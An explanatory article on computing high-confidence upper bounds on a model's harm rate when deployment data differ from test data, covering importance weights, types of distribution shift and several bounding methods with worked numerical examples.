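# Confidence bounds on a model's safety from reweighted training data

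## What does a safety bound promise, and how does distribution shift break it?

A high-confidence safety bound is a statistical upper limit on how much harm a machine learning model does. A tester first decides how large a chance of error to accept, then computes the bound from a finite sample of cases labelled by whether the model's output was harmful. Researchers still certify classifiers with the exact confidence interval for a proportion that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. The bound may no longer hold if the model is used on a different population of cases from the one sampled. If the tester knows how much more or less common each kind of case will be in the new population, they can estimate the harm there with a reweighted average over the old sample.

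The *training distribution*, P, produced the available labelled data, including the developer's held-out test data. The *deployment distribution*, Q, produces the cases that the model receives in use. The user chooses a *safety quantity*, a number that must stay low enough in deployment, and a *tolerance*, the largest value of that number they will accept.

The simplest safety quantity is a harm rate, but an error gap between groups can also serve as one. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017) uses data on 43,303 university students to predict grade averages from nine entrance exams. Its safety quantity is the difference between men's and women's mean prediction errors, with a tolerance of 0.05 grade points. Standard regression methods over-predicted the men's grades and under-predicted the women's. The paper's algorithms kept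 the gap within the tolerance with approximately 95% probability.

The safety quantity has value s(P) under P and s(Q) under Q, and the two can differ even when the model stays the same. *RAW* (2026), a study of what happens after a chatbot refuses a request, measured one fixed version of GPT-4o on two pools of conversations from the same platform. A refusal lowered the chance that the user continued by 7.6 percentage points in general traffic, and by 2.9 points in a pool with a larger share of risky requests. These figures measure lost engagement for the operator rather than harm, but harm rates also depend on both the model and its users.

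### Why an estimate is not enough

A tester can only estimate a safety quantity by averaging over a sample, and another sample would give a different average. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark for the advice that language models give, includes a test with zero failures in 65 responses. The estimated failure rate is 0%, but the 95% interval extends to 5.6%, or about one failure in eighteen. A model that failed that often would still produce 65 responses without a failure about 2% of the time.

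A *high-confidence upper bound* is a number, computed from data, that lies at or above the true safety quantity with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the data. The *failure probability* δ is the largest allowed chance that the bound is wrong. If D is a sample from P and U(D) is the bound that the tester computes from it, the promise is

Pr( U(D) ≥ s(P) ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Only the sample D is random in that probability. If a thousand testers each drew their own sample from P and computed a bound with δ = 0.05, on average at most fifty of them would get a bound below the true value. A single tester has only one sample and one bound, and cannot tell whether that bound is below the true value.

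The tolerance limits the share of outputs that may be harmful, while δ limits the chance that the draw of the data makes the bound fail. A δ of 0.05 therefore does not mean that 5% of the outputs may be harmful, and a user could combine it with a tolerance of one harm in a million. Park, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift*, make this distinction with the phrase "probably approximately correct" (PAC), where "probably" refers to the draw of the data and "approximately correct" refers to the share of new cases on which the predictor errs.

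*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) contrasts the high-probability guarantee with the weaker one that conformal methods usually give. These methods calibrate a predictor on held-out data to limit its expected loss, which is an average. Suppose a procedure yields a model with a 1% harm rate for half of all possible samples and a 9% harm rate for the other half. It meets a 5% limit on average, but half of the samples lead to a model over the limit, ten times the share that δ = 0.05 permits. However, the high-probability guarantee doesn't limit how bad the model can be for the 5% of samples on which the guarantee may fail.

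Thomas and colleagues state the promise for a whole training algorithm as Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ. Here a is the algorithm, a(D) is the model it returns when given the data D, and g is the safety quantity minus the tolerance, so a positive g means the model is unacceptable. The algorithm meets this condition if it releases a model only when the upper bound on the model's safety quantity is within the tolerance. It can then release an unacceptable model only when the bound was too low, which happens with probability at most δ.

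A bound can be valid and still be useless because it is too loose to fall below the tolerance. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated how many test cases a developer needs to certify a predictor against a 10% error limit, with a failure probability of 0.05 and an 80% chance of success. If the true error is 5%, a single group needs 179 cases, and fifty groups certified together need 450 each. If the true error is 9%, the fifty groups need 13,407 each. So a model can be safe even when the developer has too little data to certify it. Priye and colleagues also say that the tester must fix the distribution before drawing the sample, along with the predictor's scoring rule, the division into groups and the order in which the tester tries thresholds.

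### A worked example

A developer tests a model on 10,000 held-out cases from P. Group A makes up 90% of the cases, and the model causes harm in 1% of them. Group B makes up the other 10%, and the model causes harm in 6% of those. The tolerance is 5% and δ is 0.05. In deployment, the mix shifts to 60% A and 40% B, but the harm rate within each group stays the same. For simplicity, we assume the sample rates equal the true ones.

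| | Group A | Group B | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful outcomes in the test | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Harm rate | 1% | 6% | 1.5% under P, 3.0% under Q |
| Share under P | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Share under Q | 60% | 40% | 100% |

The overall rates are weighted averages of the group rates:

s(P) = 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 6% = 1.5%

s(Q) = 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 6% = 3.0%

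Before release, the developer knows only the test results. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded numbers, gives an upper bound by adding a margin of √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ) to the observed 1.5%, where n is the number of cases. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 1.2 percentage points, so the bound is about 2.7%. This is well within the tolerance, so the developer releases the model.

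The bound of 2.7% holds for P, where the harm rate is 1.5%, but not for Q, where it is 3.0%. The developer calculated the bound correctly, and the sample was not unlucky. For the bound to reach 3.0%, the sample would have needed a harm rate of nearly 1.8%, which happens in only about one in a hundred samples of this size from P. A procedure with a nominal failure probability of 5% therefore fails about 99% of the time when someone reads its output as a claim about deployment.

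More data from P pushes the bound further below the harm rate under Q. With 100,000 cases the bound drops to about 1.9%, and with a million to about 1.6%, approaching the 1.5% harm rate under P. With only 1,000 cases the bound would have been about 5.4%. That bound holds for Q, but only because it is so loose, and it would have kept the model from release. A sharper formula has the same effect as more data. For 150 harms in 10,000 cases, the Clopper–Pearson method gives about 1.7%, which is further from the deployment rate than Hoeffding's 2.7%.

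In this example the deployment is still acceptable, because the 3.0% harm rate is within the 5% tolerance. But if group B made up 90% of deployment, the harm rate would be 5.5%, which exceeds the tolerance. The test would still produce 2.7%, because the unweighted calculation doesn't depend on Q.

A bound that holds for every possible mix would have to cover a deployment made up entirely of group B, where the harm rate is 6%. No amount of data could reliably bring that bound under the tolerance, so the developer would have to withhold a model that is in fact acceptable at 60/40. To release this model on good grounds, the developer has to use some knowledge of Q when calculating the bound.

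s(Q) exceeds s(P) by 1.5 percentage points because group B's share rises by 30 points and its harm rate is 5 points above group A's (0.30 × 5 = 1.5). *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) contains a general version for any number of groups, in which the effect depends on how far the shares move, how much the group risks differ, and whether the shares move toward the riskier groups or away from them. If the two groups had equal harm rates, no change in the mix would matter. A shift toward group A would have left the 2.7% bound true, but looser than necessary.

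### How often does the mix change?

Such a shift can occur in university admissions, where a university fits its predictor to past students but the next applicants may include a different share of women. *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) addresses this kind of change. Park and colleagues mention a self-driving car trained on day and night images but driven at night. For chatbots, the mix of questions changes within months. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations with its chatbot Claude between November 2025 and February 2026, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%.

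Usage follows shorter cycles on top of that drift. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) put the personal share at around 35% on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. It also found that tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A test sample collected from Monday to Friday therefore doesn't represent Saturday's usage.

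The users change too. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of usage. OpenAI's summary of the same research, *How people are using ChatGPT*, adds that among users with recognisably masculine or feminine names, the share with feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025. These figures don't measure harm by category, so we can't tell from them how much any particular harm rate changes as the shares shift.

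Some experiments measure the damage to a guarantee. Priye and colleagues used CLINC, a collection of requests to a virtual assistant. Some requests are out of scope, meaning they fit none of the tasks the assistant can handle. These make up 6.25% of the evaluation pool and 18.18% of the official test mixture. When the researchers raised the share to 30%, the precision of a filter they had set for 90% fell to 75.3%.

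*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar failure when question difficulty changes. The researchers used easy questions to calibrate a rule for when a language model should answer, with the aim of keeping risk under 10%. On questions that a separate reference model rated as hard, the risk was 23.3%. The problem disappeared when the researchers used the model's own uncertainty to define which questions were hard, but only because the rule declined to answer any of those questions.

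The failure can also occur in only one direction. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) describes a method that certifies the opening steps of a model's reasoning as error-free.

*Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* reports that when its method was calibrated on arithmetic for a 5% risk and applied to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, the risk was 14.8%. Calibrating on GSM8K and applying the method to arithmetic gave a risk of 5.1%. This is a harsher test than the 60/40 example because the task itself changed along with the frequencies, and no list of group shares could fully describe that change.

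### Why not test on deployment data?

Labelled cases from Q would solve this problem. If the rate in a sample of about 3,750 cases from Q matched the true rate of 3.0%, Hoeffding's inequality would put the bound at the 5% tolerance. But developers can rarely get such a sample before release.

The most basic reason is that the cases do not exist yet. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) notes that AI companies probe their models for harmful behaviour before deployment to infer what the models will do afterwards, on queries that nobody has sent. A limited trial with real users would produce some of those queries, but it would also expose the users to the harm the developer wants to rule out, and its participants may not resemble later users.

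Labels can also arrive late or not at all. The grade averages that Thomas and colleagues predicted cover a student's first three semesters, so a university would have to wait a year and a half for labels on this year's applicants, and it would never get labels for the applicants it rejected. Even a label that a human reviewer can assign immediately takes the reviewer's time, and the developer needs new labels whenever the mix changes. *RAW* recommends that operators repeat its measurement periodically, for example every quarter.

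Unlabelled information about Q is much easier to get. Park and colleagues designed their method for testers who have labelled examples from P but only unlabelled ones from Q, such as night-time images in which nobody has marked the obstacles. In the worked example, a developer who can count or forecast how many users will belong to group B can learn that the mix will be 60/40 without judging any new outputs. The old test set already contains 1,000 labelled cases from group B.

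## How does reweighting make training data speak for deployment?

In the worked example, group B is 10% of the test set but will be 40% of deployment. The developer can correct for this by counting each group B case four times as heavily as an ordinary average would. Group A's share falls from 90% to 60%, so each of its cases counts two-thirds as much. These multipliers are called *importance weights*. A case's importance weight is its probability under Q divided by its probability under P.

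To see why this works, take the harm rate under Q and multiply and divide each term by the group's share under P:

s(Q) = 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 6%

= 0.9 × (0.6 / 0.9) × 1% + 0.1 × (0.4 / 0.1) × 6%

= 0.9 × 0.667 × 1% + 0.1 × 4 × 6% = 3.0%

The value hasn't changed, but each term now starts with a share under P. The sum is therefore an average over P, and the developer has a sample from P. In that sample, the 90 harmful outcomes in group A count for 0.667 each and the 60 in group B count for 4 each. The weighted total is 300 out of 10,000, or 3.0%.

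### The general identity

The same step works for any number of groups, and for cases that don't fall into groups at all. Let z stand for everything about a case: the input, the correct label, the user's group, the model's output and whether that output did harm. Let H(z) be the number that the tester wants to average, which for a harm rate is 1 if the output was harmful and 0 otherwise. If p(z) and q(z) are the probabilities of the case under P and Q, then

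E_Q[H] = Σ q(z) H(z) = Σ p(z) · ( q(z) / p(z) ) · H(z) = E_P[wH], where w(z) = q(z) / p(z).

For continuous quantities, densities replace the probabilities and an integral replaces the sum. This change-of-measure identity is also the basis of importance sampling, a long-established simulation technique that *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) examines in detail. A researcher running a simulation can choose P to make the estimate precise, but a developer with an old test set has to accept the P that produced it.

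The middle step divides by p(z), so it fails if a case has probability zero under P but not under Q. The identity therefore requires the *support condition*, which is that every case that can occur under Q can also occur under P. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (Liu and Ziebart, 2017) includes the same condition in its version of the identity. If a third group appeared in deployment but had no cases in the test set, reweighting could not supply the missing outcomes. A case that can occur only under P causes no problem, because its weight is zero.

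So far the weight depends on the whole of z, including whether the output was harmful. Nobody knows how much more common harmful cases will be in deployment, since that is what the test is meant to find out. The way around this is to pick out the variable v whose frequency shifts, such as the group, and factor both distributions:

w(z) = [ q(v) · q(rest of z given v) ] / [ p(v) · p(rest of z given v) ]

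If the rest of the case, given v, has the same distribution under P and Q, those two factors cancel and leave w = q(v) / p(v). This assumption is called *stable conditionals*, and it allowed the developer to compute the weights 0.667 and 4 from the group shares alone. The 3.0% requires only that the average harm within each group be the same under P and Q, but the full assumption makes the same weights valid for any other safety quantity.

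### Covariate, label and demographic shift

The literature distinguishes three kinds of shift according to which variable plays the part of v.

| | What changes | What stays the same | Weight | What the tester must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Frequencies of inputs, x | Distribution of labels given inputs | q(x) / p(x) | How common each input is under P and under Q |
| Label shift | Frequencies of labels, y | Distribution of inputs given labels | q(y) / p(y) | The share of each label under P and under Q |
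| Demographic shift | Frequencies of one attribute, t | Everything else given that attribute | q(t) / p(t) | The share of each group under P and under Q |

The covariate-shift weight q(x)/p(x) goes back to Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), which used it to weight the training examples when fitting a model. In fitting, the weights matter only when the model is too simple to express the true relation between inputs and labels, because otherwise an unweighted fit would also approach the truth as the data grew. But an unweighted test can give the wrong harm rate however good the model is.

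Computing this weight requires no labels from Q, but it does require knowing how often each input occurs under both distributions. These frequencies are easy to get if the input is one of five age brackets. For images or free text, they can't be determined directly, so the tester has to estimate their ratio from unlabelled examples of both distributions, which introduces additional errors.

Label shift is common in medicine. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical classifier that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. Only 0.1% of the patients in its training set have pneumonia, but in January it suddenly predicts pneumonia for 5% of patients. Pneumonia has become more frequent, but X-rays of patients with pneumonia look the same as before. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (Si, Park and colleagues, 2023)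 notes that label shift can also occur because curators often balance the classes in a training set when those classes are unbalanced in the real world.

q(y), the share of each label in deployment, is hard to measure because nobody has labelled the deployment cases. Lipton and colleagues estimate it from the classifier's own predictions. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, and flags 24% of all patients in deployment. If π is the share who are sick, then 0.8π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.24, so π is 20%. If 10% of the training patients were sick, the weight is 0.2 / 0.1 = 2 for a sick patient and 0.8 / 0.9 = 0.89 for a healthy one. With more than two labels, there is a system of linear equations to solve. Its coefficients come from the confusion matrix, a table of how often each predicted label occurs together with each true label. The system has a unique solution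 only if the matrix is invertible. It isn't invertible if, for example, the classifier flags sick and healthy patients equally often, because the share of patients flagged then doesn't depend on π.

Demographic shift, as Giguere and colleagues define it, requires the least information about deployment. The calculation needs only a forecast of the group shares, not any deployment cases. The attribute that defines the groups need not be an input to the model. Some laws forbid employers to use race or sex in hiring decisions, but a tester who has recorded race or sex for the test cases can still weight the cases by it. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) applies weights of this kind to the test sets of two standard fairness benchmarks, Adult Income and COMPAS, to simulate how a fixed model would behave under other group mixes.

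A weight that uses only two group shares requires little information, but everything else about the cases has to stay the same within each group, including the questions that users ask. A weight based on the full input allows the questions to change and requires only that the labels for any given question stay stable, but the tester must know how frequent the questions are.

The right weight depends on how the data changed, so a tester can't just pick the one that is easiest to compute. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts pneumonia only from whether a patient has a cough. During an epidemic, a coughing patient becomes more likely to have pneumonia, so the distribution of labels given inputs changes. Weighting by the frequency of coughs would keep the risk for a coughing patient at its old level and underestimate the number of sick patients. They tie the choice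 to causation, with covariate shift suited to predicting effects from causes and label shift suited to predicting causes from effects, such as a disease from its symptoms.

### Rates among only some of the cases

Many safety quantities are averages over only part of the data. A classifier's false-positive rate, for example, is the share of truly negative cases that it wrongly marks as positive, so it excludes truly positive cases. Giguere and colleagues write such quantities as E[H | ξ], the average of H over cases where the event ξ occurs. One of their examples is a 20% limit on a classifier's false-positive rate for women, where ξ is the event that the person is a woman and the true label is negative. The attribute whose frequencies shift could be a different one, such as race.

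The weight q(t)/p(t) is wrong for these quantities. It compares the groups' shares among all cases, but the average runs only over cases in ξ, and the groups' shares there can be quite different. Giguere and colleagues derive a corrected weight, φ(t), in four steps. Start by splitting the deployment rate by group:

E_Q[H | ξ] = Σ Pr_Q(t | ξ) · E_Q[H | ξ, t]

By stable conditionals, the rate within each group is the same under P and Q, so E_P[H | ξ, t] can replace E_Q[H | ξ, t]. Next, multiply and divide by the group's share of ξ under P:

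E_Q[H | ξ] = Σ Pr_P(t | ξ) · φ(t) · E_P[H | ξ, t] = E_P[φ(T)H | ξ], where φ(t) = Pr_Q(t | ξ) / Pr_P(t | ξ).

This step uses the support condition again. (The theorem in the paper prints the condition as Pr(T = t) ≥ 0, which every probability satisfies. The division needs the probability to be strictly positive for each group that enters the deployment average.)

The numerator of φ(t) still refers to deployment, so the last step rewrites it with Bayes' rule. Stable conditionals also imply that each group has the same share of its cases in ξ as before, Pr_Q(ξ | t) = Pr_P(ξ | t). The result is

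φ(t) = Pr_P(ξ | t) · q(t) / [ Pr_P(t | ξ) · Σ_u Pr_P(ξ | u) · q(u) ],

where u runs over all the groups. Only the deployment shares q have to come from the user, because the developer can estimate everything else from the labelled training data.

Applying Bayes' rule to the denominator as well gives a simpler form that shows what was wrong with the plain ratio:

φ(t) = ( q(t) / p(t) ) × ( Pr_P(ξ) / Pr_Q(ξ) )

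The plain ratio is off by the same factor for every group, and the factor is 1 only if ξ is equally common in training and deployment.

Suppose the developer also tests a filter meant to block dangerous requests, and wants to know how often it blocks harmless ones. The groups are the same sizes as before. In group A, 80% of requests are harmless, and the filter blocks 5% of those. In group B, 40% are harmless, and the filter blocks 20% of those.

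| | Group A | Group B | All harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests in the test | 7,200 | 400 | 7,600 |
| Wrongly blocked | 360 | 80 | 440 |
| Share of harmless requests under P | 94.7% | 5.3% | 100% |
| Share of harmless requests under Q | 75% | 25% | 100% |
| Plain ratio q(t)/p(t) | 0.667 | 4 | |
| Corrected weight φ(t) | 0.792 | 4.75 | |

The false-positive rate in deployment will be 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 20% = 8.75%. The plain ratio gives (0.667 × 360 + 4 × 80) / 7,600, or about 7.4%, which would look acceptable under a limit of 8%. The corrected weights give (0.792 × 360 + 4.75 × 80) / 7,600 = 8.75%. They are larger than the plain ratios by a factor of 76 / 64, or about 1.19, because harmless requests make up 76% of the training cases and 64% of the deployment cases.

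The error is even larger for a rate measured within one of the shifting groups. The filter's false-positive rate in group B is 20% however large group B becomes, and φ is 1 because group B makes up all the relevant cases before and after the shift. Using the plain ratio would multiply the rate by four, giving 80%.

### Three ways to average

Once the tester has the right weights, there are three formulas to choose from. The *plain weighted mean*, (1/n) Σ wᵢHᵢ, gave the 3.0% above. The *self-normalised mean*, Σ wᵢHᵢ / Σ wᵢ, divides by the total weight in the sample instead of the number of cases. The *stratified mean*, Σ q(t)H̄ₜ, takes the average H̄ₜ within each group and combines these averages in the deployment proportions q(t).

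All three give 3.0% on the developer's test set, because group B makes up exactly 10% of it. They differ when the sample's mix is off by chance. Suppose the developer had drawn an unusually lopsided sample of 1,100 cases from group B and 8,900 from group A, with the same harm rates of 6% and 1%. The plain mean would be 3.23%, the self-normalised mean 3.13% and the stratified mean 3.00%. The extra group B cases raise the plain mean, and nothing offsets the error. The self-normalised mean divides by the total weight, which those cases also raise, so part of the error cancels. The stratified mean does not depend on the sample's mix.

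The identity implies that the plain mean is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible samples is exactly s(Q). The self-normalised mean is slightly biased because it is a ratio of two random quantities. Elvira and colleagues explain that this bias typically shrinks in proportion to 1/n, much faster than the random error, but can matter in small samples. For the developer's 10,000 cases, the bias is about 0.0004 percentage points by the usual approximation.

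In exchange, the self-normalised mean needs the weights only up to a constant factor, since any constant cancels. Because φ(t) is a constant multiple of q(t)/p(t), the self-normalised mean gives the correct 8.75% for the filter even with the plain ratio. It also can't give a harm rate above 100%, whereas the plain mean can if a sample happens to contain too many heavily weighted cases.

The stratified mean is unbiased as long as every group has at least one case in the sample. It works well with two groups, but with thousands of small groups some would be empty, and with continuous inputs there are no groups to average within. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* estimates the training shares in its weights from the test set. With such weights, the plain mean equals the stratified mean, because the estimated share cancels against the count of cases in each group.

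The *standard error* measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true value as the sample varies. For the plain mean, the variance of a single term is

E_P[w²H²] − s(Q)² = 0.9 × 0.667² × 0.01 + 0.1 × 4² × 0.06 − 0.03² ≈ 0.099.

Dividing by 10,000 and taking the square root gives 0.31 percentage points. For the stratified mean, the variance is the sum of q(t)² × r(1 − r) / nₜ over the groups, where r is the group's harm rate and nₜ its number of cases. Its square root is also 0.31 points, as is the standard error of the self-normalised mean. Chance variation in the mix of groups accounts for about 5% of the plain mean's variance. Nearly all the rest comes from the small number of group B cases, which is the same whichever formula is used.

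The self-normalised mean is often steadier than the plain one, but Elvira and colleagues point out that neither has the smaller variance in every problem. If the harm rates in the example were reversed, with 6% in group A and 1% in group B, the plain mean would have a standard error of 0.196 points and the self-normalised mean 0.200. The plain mean is also easier to turn into a bound, because it is an ordinary average of independent terms and the standard results for bounding such averages apply to it.

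### What a weighted sample is worth

Weighting costs precision, because a few cases end up carrying much of the average. In the example, the 1,000 cases from group B hold 40% of the total weight. The usual measure of this loss is the *effective sample size*, which is roughly how many unweighted observations a weighted sample is worth:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The developer's weights add up to 9,000 × 0.667 + 1,000 × 4 = 10,000. Their squares add up to 4,000 + 16,000 = 20,000, so the average squared weight, or second moment, is 2.0. The effective sample size is 10,000² / 20,000 = 5,000. It would be 10,000 if all the weights were equal, and it falls as they become more unequal.

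The formula comes from setting two variances equal. The self-normalised mean has a variance of about E_P[w²(H − s(Q))²] / n, and the mean of m cases drawn directly from Q has a variance of Var_Q(H) / m. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) treats (H − s(Q))² as unrelated to the weights, so the first variance becomes E_P[w²] · Var_Q(H) / n. Equating the two gives m = n / E_P[w²], which is 10,000 / 2.0 = 5,000 in the example.

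But in the example the weights and harm are related, because harm is concentrated in the group with the large weights. A direct sample of 5,000 cases from Q would have a standard error of 0.24 points, compared with the developer's 0.31. A direct sample of about 3,000 cases would match 0.31. The formula therefore overstates the precision of the reweighted estimate when the shift is towards the riskier group, which is the kind of shift that worries a safety tester most.

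The formula can also be too pessimistic. With the harm rates reversed, it still gives 5,000 because the weights are unchanged, but the self-normalised mean is as precise as a direct sample of about 9,600. Elvira and colleagues say such errors arise because H has dropped out of the formula. The same weighted sample can estimate one quantity well and another very badly, but a number computed from the weights alone is the same for both. Elvira and colleagues also note that the formula always gives a value between 1 and n, so it can't show that an estimator has infinite variance or is more precise than direct sampling. A developer who has the labelled outcomes can avoid the approximation by estimating the variance of wH directly from the test set.

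## How does a weighted sample become a confidence bound?

The developer has a weighted harm rate of 3.0% and needs a high-confidence upper bound on the deployment rate, with δ = 0.05. The deployment rate equals the mean of wH under P, and each test case gives one independent observation X = wH, so the task is to bound the mean of X from above. Of the 10,000 observations, 9,850 are 0, 90 are 0.667 and 60 are 4.

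In this section the developer knows the weights exactly, and no weight exceeds a limit b, which is 4 in the example. X therefore lies between 0 and b. Most published bounds apply to numbers between 0 and 1, so the tester divides X by b, computes the bound and multiplies the result by b. The formulas below include this rescaling.

Some of these bounds are exact, meaning the chance of failure is at most δ at every sample size, for any distribution that meets the stated conditions. For the others, the chance of failure only approaches δ as the sample grows. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) calls an algorithm "safe" if it uses an exact bound, and "semi-safe" if its guarantee also needs a false but reasonable assumption, such as a normally distributed sample mean.

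### Bounds that use only the range

Hoeffding's inequality, which gave 2.7% for the unweighted test, becomes

U = X̄ + b √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ),

where X̄ is the weighted mean. The only change to the margin is the factor b. The unweighted margin of 1.22 percentage points grows to 4.9, so the bound is 7.9%. This bound is exact, and it requires only independent observations and a known range.

The bound is loose because it has to hold for every distribution between 0 and b, including the one with the largest variance, where half the observations are 0 and half are b. That variance is b²/4, or 4 in the example. The actual variance of X is 0.099, about forty times smaller, but the formula does not use it.

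Park and colleagues include an even simpler exact method among their baselines. No case has a weight above b, so s(Q) can't exceed b × s(P). The tester can therefore compute an ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound under P and multiply it by b. In the example this gives 4 × 1.72%, or about 6.9%, a full percentage point lower than the Hoeffding bound. But the method treats every case as if it had the largest weight. Even with more data, the bound would only approach 4 × 1.5% = 6%, so this model could never pass a 5% test.

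### Adding the variance

If the developer knew the variance V of X, Bennett's inequality would give a tighter exact bound:

U = X̄ + √( 2V ln(1/δ) / n ) + b ln(1/δ) / 3n

With V = 0.099, this is about 3.8%. The range b now appears only in the last term, which shrinks as 1/n and adds just 0.04 percentage points here. However, V depends on the harm rates in the two groups, which the developer is trying to find out.

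Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, replace V with the sample variance V̂. The sample variance can be too low by chance, so they spend half of δ on a separate bound for the standard deviation and the other half on Bennett's inequality. Combining the two gives the *empirical Bernstein bound*:

U = X̄ + √( 2V̂ ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7b ln(2/δ) / 3(n − 1)

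The variance term is 0.86 points and the last term is 0.34 points, so the bound is about 4.2%. It is exact under the same conditions as Hoeffding's. Not knowing the variance makes the bound about 0.4 points higher than Bennett's 3.8%, mostly because the last term's coefficient rises from 1/3 to 7/3.

For this model, the empirical Bernstein bound is much tighter than Hoeffding's because harm is rare. If X were 0 half the time and 4 the other half, the empirical Bernstein bound would be the looser one.

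### Student's t and the bootstrap

The most familiar method adds a multiple of the standard error:

U = X̄ + t × √( V̂ / n ),

where t is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For 10,000 cases t is 1.645 and the standard error is 0.315 points, so the bound is about 3.5%.

The t bound is exact only if the observations follow a normal distribution. The developer's observations are far from normal, since 98.5% of them are zero and 0.6% are 4. The usual justification for the bound is the central limit theorem, by which the average of many observations is approximately normal even when the observations are not. More skewed observations require a larger sample, and rare harm with large weights makes them very skewed. Nearly all the information about the upper tail comes from a small number of heavily weighted harmful cases. A sample with too few of these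 cases has both a low mean and a low standard deviation, so the margin is small when the estimate is too low and a large margin is most needed.

With 60 heavily weighted harms, the bound fails only slightly more often than it should. A standard correction for skewness puts the true failure rate of the 3.5% bound at about 6% instead of 5%. But if the developer had only 200 test cases, about 30% of samples would contain no harmful case from group B, because 0.994 to the power of 200 is 0.30. In nearly all of those samples, the t bound falls below the true rate of 3.0%. With two harmful cases from group A and none from group B, for example, it is 1.4%. So the bound fails about 30% of the time, six times the allowed rate δ. About one sample in twenty contains no harm in either group, and then the bound is zero.

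Thomas and colleagues found the opposite problem when they used t bounds on importance-weighted data from sequences of decisions, where they wanted a *lower* bound on how well a new policy performs. They simulated a gamma distribution, which has a heavy upper tail like that of their weighted data, and computed 95% lower bounds from samples of 20 to 2,000 observations, with 100,000 trials at each size. The t bound failed less than 5% of the time at small sample sizes, and its failure rate approached 5% as the samples grew. An exact bound that cuts off large values never failed, so it was much looser than necessary.

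When a sample misses the rare large values, its mean is too low. This doesn't hurt a lower bound, but it can put an upper bound below the true value. A tester who bounds a harm rate from above therefore can't rely on evidence that t bounds are conservative for a policy's performance, which is bounded from below.

The *bootstrap* replaces the normal approximation with simulation. The tester draws n observations from the sample with replacement, records their mean, and repeats this many times. The spread of these means approximates how much the mean would vary across real samples. Thomas and colleagues use 2,000 repetitions and a version called BCa, which corrects for bias and skewness. In their simulation, its failure rate stayed near 5% at every sample size. They note that medical researchers commonly use it.

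In the running example, BCa gives about 3.6%, slightly above the t bound because it allows for the skewness. It is still an approximation. If the 200-case sample contains no harmful case from group B, neither does any resample, so the bootstrap can't account for such cases.

### Turning the test set into a deployment sample

Park and colleagues' main method uses *rejection sampling*, which von Neumann published in 1951, instead of weighted averages. The tester keeps each test case with probability w/b, and the kept cases follow the deployment distribution.

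A case z appears in the test set with probability p(z) and survives with probability w(z)/b. The probability that it appears and survives is

p(z) × ( q(z) / p(z) ) / b = q(z) / b.

The factor 1/b is the same for every case, so the kept cases follow Q. The overall chance of keeping a case is also 1/b, so on average n/b cases remain.

In the example, group B's weight equals b, so all 1,000 of its cases survive. Group A's cases survive with probability 0.667/4, or one in six, which leaves about 1,500 of the 9,000. The resulting sample has about 2,500 cases and the same 60/40 mix as deployment. About 15 of the 90 harmful cases from group A remain, along with all 60 from group B, so the harm rate is 75 in 2,500, or 3.0%.

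These are ordinary unweighted draws from Q, and each either is harmful or isn't, so the number of harmful cases follows a binomial distribution. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the harm rate at which a count as low as the observed one would have probability δ. For N kept cases with k harms, it is the value θ that solves

Pr( Binomial(N, θ) ≤ k ) = δ.

For 75 harms in 2,500 cases, the bound is about 3.6%. This bound is exact, even for very small samples. If 50 cases from the 200-case test survived and none were harmful, it would be 5.8%, whereas the t bound would be zero.

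Discarding three-quarters of the data gives a tighter bound than the empirical Bernstein formula, which uses all of it. The discarded cases all come from group A, which contributes little to the uncertainty. The weighted estimate was only about as precise as 3,000 direct draws from Q, so using only 2,500 cases loses little precision. Discarding the rest also lets the developer use the binomial distribution itself instead of an inequality that must hold for every distribution with the same range and variance.

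The random selection adds noise. If four more of group A's harmful cases had been selected, the bound would be about 3.8%, and with four fewer it would be just under 3.5%. Variations of this size are typical. Park and colleagues' guarantee covers both this randomness and the randomness in drawing the data, but only if the tester makes the selection once. A developer who repeated the selection until the bound was low enough would lose the guarantee.

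Park and colleagues compared this method with the multiply-by-b baseline on DomainNet, a collection of images of 345 kinds of object in six styles. For each image, the methods had to output a set of labels that missed the true one at most 10% of the time. When deployment consisted only of sketches, the baseline's sets averaged 142 labels and missed the true one 2% of the time. The sets from rejection sampling averaged 28 labels and missed it 9.7% of the time. For two of the other styles, the baseline returned all 345 labels. The weights in this experiment were estimates, and a simple Clopper–Pearson bound doesn't account for error in them.

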